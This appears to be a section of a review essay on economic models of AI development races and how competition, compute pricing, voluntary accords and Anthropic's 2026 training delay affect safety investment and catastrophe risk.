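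Competition can also increase safety investment if customers reward it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies firms that compete for customers while using the same AI provider. It finds that competition pushes these firms to invest more in safety, but also reduces the profits that pay for it. The provider's own safety spending protects every firm that uses its system, so the firms spend less themselves, but total investment does not fall.

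*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models how firms decide when to deploy AI. Firms may deploy too early to gain the advantage of being first, especially if their technologies are similar. They may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experience. How careful they are therefore depends not only on the number of competitors but also on what the first to deploy gains and what the others can learn by watching.

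### The price of computing power

A government might try to make AI safer by subsidising computing power, since developers could then afford more safety research. They could also afford more capable systems, which may be harder to make safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this with two formulas:

performance = B × (computing power spent on performance)^β

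odds of safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α / performance^θ

Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a safety level of 0.8. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β measure how quickly each improves with more computing power. θ, the most important number, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with odds of 4 to 1 buys four times as much computing power for each purpose. Its performance and the numerator of the safety formula both double, but the denominator also grows.

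| θ | Odds of safety afterwards | Safety level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |

Jensen and colleagues let developers choose how to divide their computing power and found the same threshold. If identical developers all pay the same price for computing power, lowering that price reduces safety when θ is greater than α/β. This result does not cover chip export controls, which raise the price for only one side.

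Subsidising one developer has less predictable effects. A small subsidy can lower safety, but a very large one can make disaster as unlikely as the government wishes. Rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the developer values performance only as a way to win. A developer that also wanted better technology sooner might keep rushing even without rivals.

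Whether it is safer to subsidise the more cautious developer depends on why the two developers differ in caution. If one is convinced that safety is far easier than its rival thinks, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise the rival. But if they differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one. That developer can then win without sacrificing as much safety, while the more worried one stays fairly careful even when it falls behind.

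Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general. To apply the results, a government would need to know θ for systems that nobody has built yet. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as language models grow, but that evidence comes from language models much weaker than those future systems and may not extend to preventing a loss of control.

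### Where the pressure to race comes from

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses illustrative numbers to model the pressure to race. Three labs go through a "takeoff" period, which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

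In the main scenario, labs at full speed spend 50 percent on capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The last two figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Waiting a month gives safety research more time, but a lab that waits alone pays for it in two ways. It loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the payoff comes later. It also loses about 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize, given a decisiveness (m) of 0.075 a month and a prize that makes up half of what the industry has at stake. The total is 2.75 percent. One lab's delay removes only a third as much danger as a delay by all three. So a lab slows down only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the takeoff, by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points.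 With n labs, a monthly discount rate r and a prize share π, this hurdle is

nr + m(n − 1)π

Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 come from discounting, 0.5 from the hazard each lab imposes on the others, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. A rule that slowed every lab equally would face a hurdle of only 0.25 points, because no lab would lose ground to another.

| Three labs | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
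|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between the risk when labs race and the risk under a common rule. If each lab already counts all the hazard it adds, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent. No single percentage measures the contest's importance, because the contest and the labs' failure to count all the hazard multiply each other's effects. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

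Gan set the contest's strength, m, to a value at which the labs would choose to spend 50 percent on research; he did not measure it. The other two forces account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 points required, so the contest has to supply the rest. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would need to be if the scenario were right. When the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of m makes 50 percent the labs' equilibrium choice, and surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent.

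With two labs, the share of computing power used for research in Gan's model falls to 11 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53 percent. With four or five labs, the share rises to 95 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent. Each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power, whereas firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model divide a fixed pool.

#### More safety work, or less speed

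If every lab has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. The labs also raise their capability research to 75 percent of their computing power, the most the rule allows. Under a common rule on speed with the same safety spending, the risk would be 4 percent.

Labs in Gan's model also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. With a 25 percent improvement, the risk would fall to 63 percent at their old pace, but because they race faster, it falls only to 66 percent. These labs cannot avoid all danger at any speed, and when safety research is better, another month of delay reduces the risk by less. Faster safety progress has the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can avoid all danger by staying at the safety threshold.

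The models also differ on what one careful developer can accomplish. According to UChicago Harris, if a firm credibly commits to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's main scenario, when one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the level a common rule would set for all three labs, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. This lowers the risk to 57 percent, achieving about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would. If the prize were smaller relative to what every surviving lab keeps, rivals could respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

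#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

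Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before. It may still lower the risk if audits lead labs to do more or better safety work. Gan's model does not include auditing, and the accord does not require companies to publish audit results. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing would be easier to sustain if auditors told rivals how fast each lab was moving.

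### Clauses about rivals

Some developers have written the logic of these models into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, also reserved the right to lower safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, reasoning that Anthropic's addition to the total risk would then be small.

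These clauses fit the stag hunt, in which each player does best to match the other. They also resemble the behaviour of participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, who responded most to their rival's last move. Anthropic's reasoning is close to Tan's, in which a state has no reason to hold back if a rival may cause the disaster anyway. The clauses fit a Prisoner's Dilemma less well, because in that game a developer would gain by cutting safety whatever its rivals did, so it would not need to wait for one of them to go first.

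But a company might write such a clause for legal reasons. Breaking a public promise can bring lawsuits and bad publicity, so lawyers like to leave room for exceptions. The clauses show what developers want to be free to do. Evidence that they would do it would have to come from a case in which a rival released a dangerous system and the developer then weakened a safeguard it would otherwise have kept.

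### Spending on safety

The most direct test of the models would measure how the share of staff, computing power or money that developers devote to safety changes with competition. No such test exists, because developers don't consistently publish these shares. Gan's figure of 5 percent is an assumption. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that the company has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but that phrase is too vague to compare with another company's budget.

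A figure for safety spending would also be hard to interpret. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell, so it is unclear whether to count it as safety spending. If a company doubled its safety budget but tripled its capability budget, the share it spent on safety would fall. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' prediction concerns a fixed pool divided among more firms, whereas new AI companies usually bring money from new investors.

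The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. It also says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work over time is limited. Most of the models predict some voluntary safety work, since a developer usually wants to avoid a disaster if it wins the race. Customers, reputation and the threat of regulation could produce the same result.

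According to the report, even a company without competitors might spend too little on preventing harms from AI, because many of those harms fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. Low spending would therefore be weak evidence of a race.

### Anthropic's delay

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said that the leading labs would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow its progress in capabilities. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

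Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to safety projects. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

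Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei described a six-week delay as "very substantial". The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. These judgements can both be right, because Anthropic can continue smaller experiments during the delay and its rivals have not stopped. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

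The difference affects what we can infer about the models from the delay. With Gan's main numbers, a lab that finished the takeoff six weeks later than its rivals would lose nearly 4 percent of its expected payoff, before counting any gain in safety, while one that finished three days later would lose about 0.3 percent. Even a company under strong pressure to race might accept that smaller loss for better security or a better reputation.

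Anthropic's delay of a training run fits models in which a leader can be more careful, and Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a team that is further ahead chooses a higher safety level, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may slow down even if its rival does not. The delay is harder to reconcile with Tan's model, in which each state tries to move just before the other, but that model is about the final launch, not a training run.

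Anthropic may also have had commercial motives. It had gone public on 19 November, and a reputation for care may attract investors and business customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. If investors approved of the delay, caution may disadvantage a developer less than the safety-speed trade-off implies. But they may have been reacting to something else in the essay, such as its proposal for legislation. Protecting the model's weights also serves Anthropic's own interests, since anyone who stole them could use them to catch up.

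Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A company in a Prisoner's Dilemma would likewise accept a long wait if its rivals had to wait too, but only a short one on its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that firms may sincerely support common rules for this reason. Yet a company could also propose a strict law because it expected Congress to reject the bill, or because smaller competitors would find the law harder to follow. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, which requires less sacrifice than delaying a model.

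OpenAI had paused training earlier in the year for a different reason. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that a security breach involving the AI platform Hugging Face had forced the pause. Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. This counts against Tan's doubt that a serious accident would slow anyone down, although a company may have to stop after a breach just to repair the damage.

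Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing. Kydd's model gives a reason to agree, because in it restraint reassures a rival only if a greedy player would lose too much by imitating it, and a greedy player would not lose that much from a postponement of a few days.

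The next few months could provide a rough test of these models. If Anthropic's delay is a believable commitment, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model implies that its competitors will slow down too, while in Gan's main scenario a small slowdown by one lab has almost no effect on the others. But competitors rarely announce when they had planned to start training, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether any of them waited. A competitor could also postpone a training run because of a chip shortage or new regulation and call the delay a safety measure.
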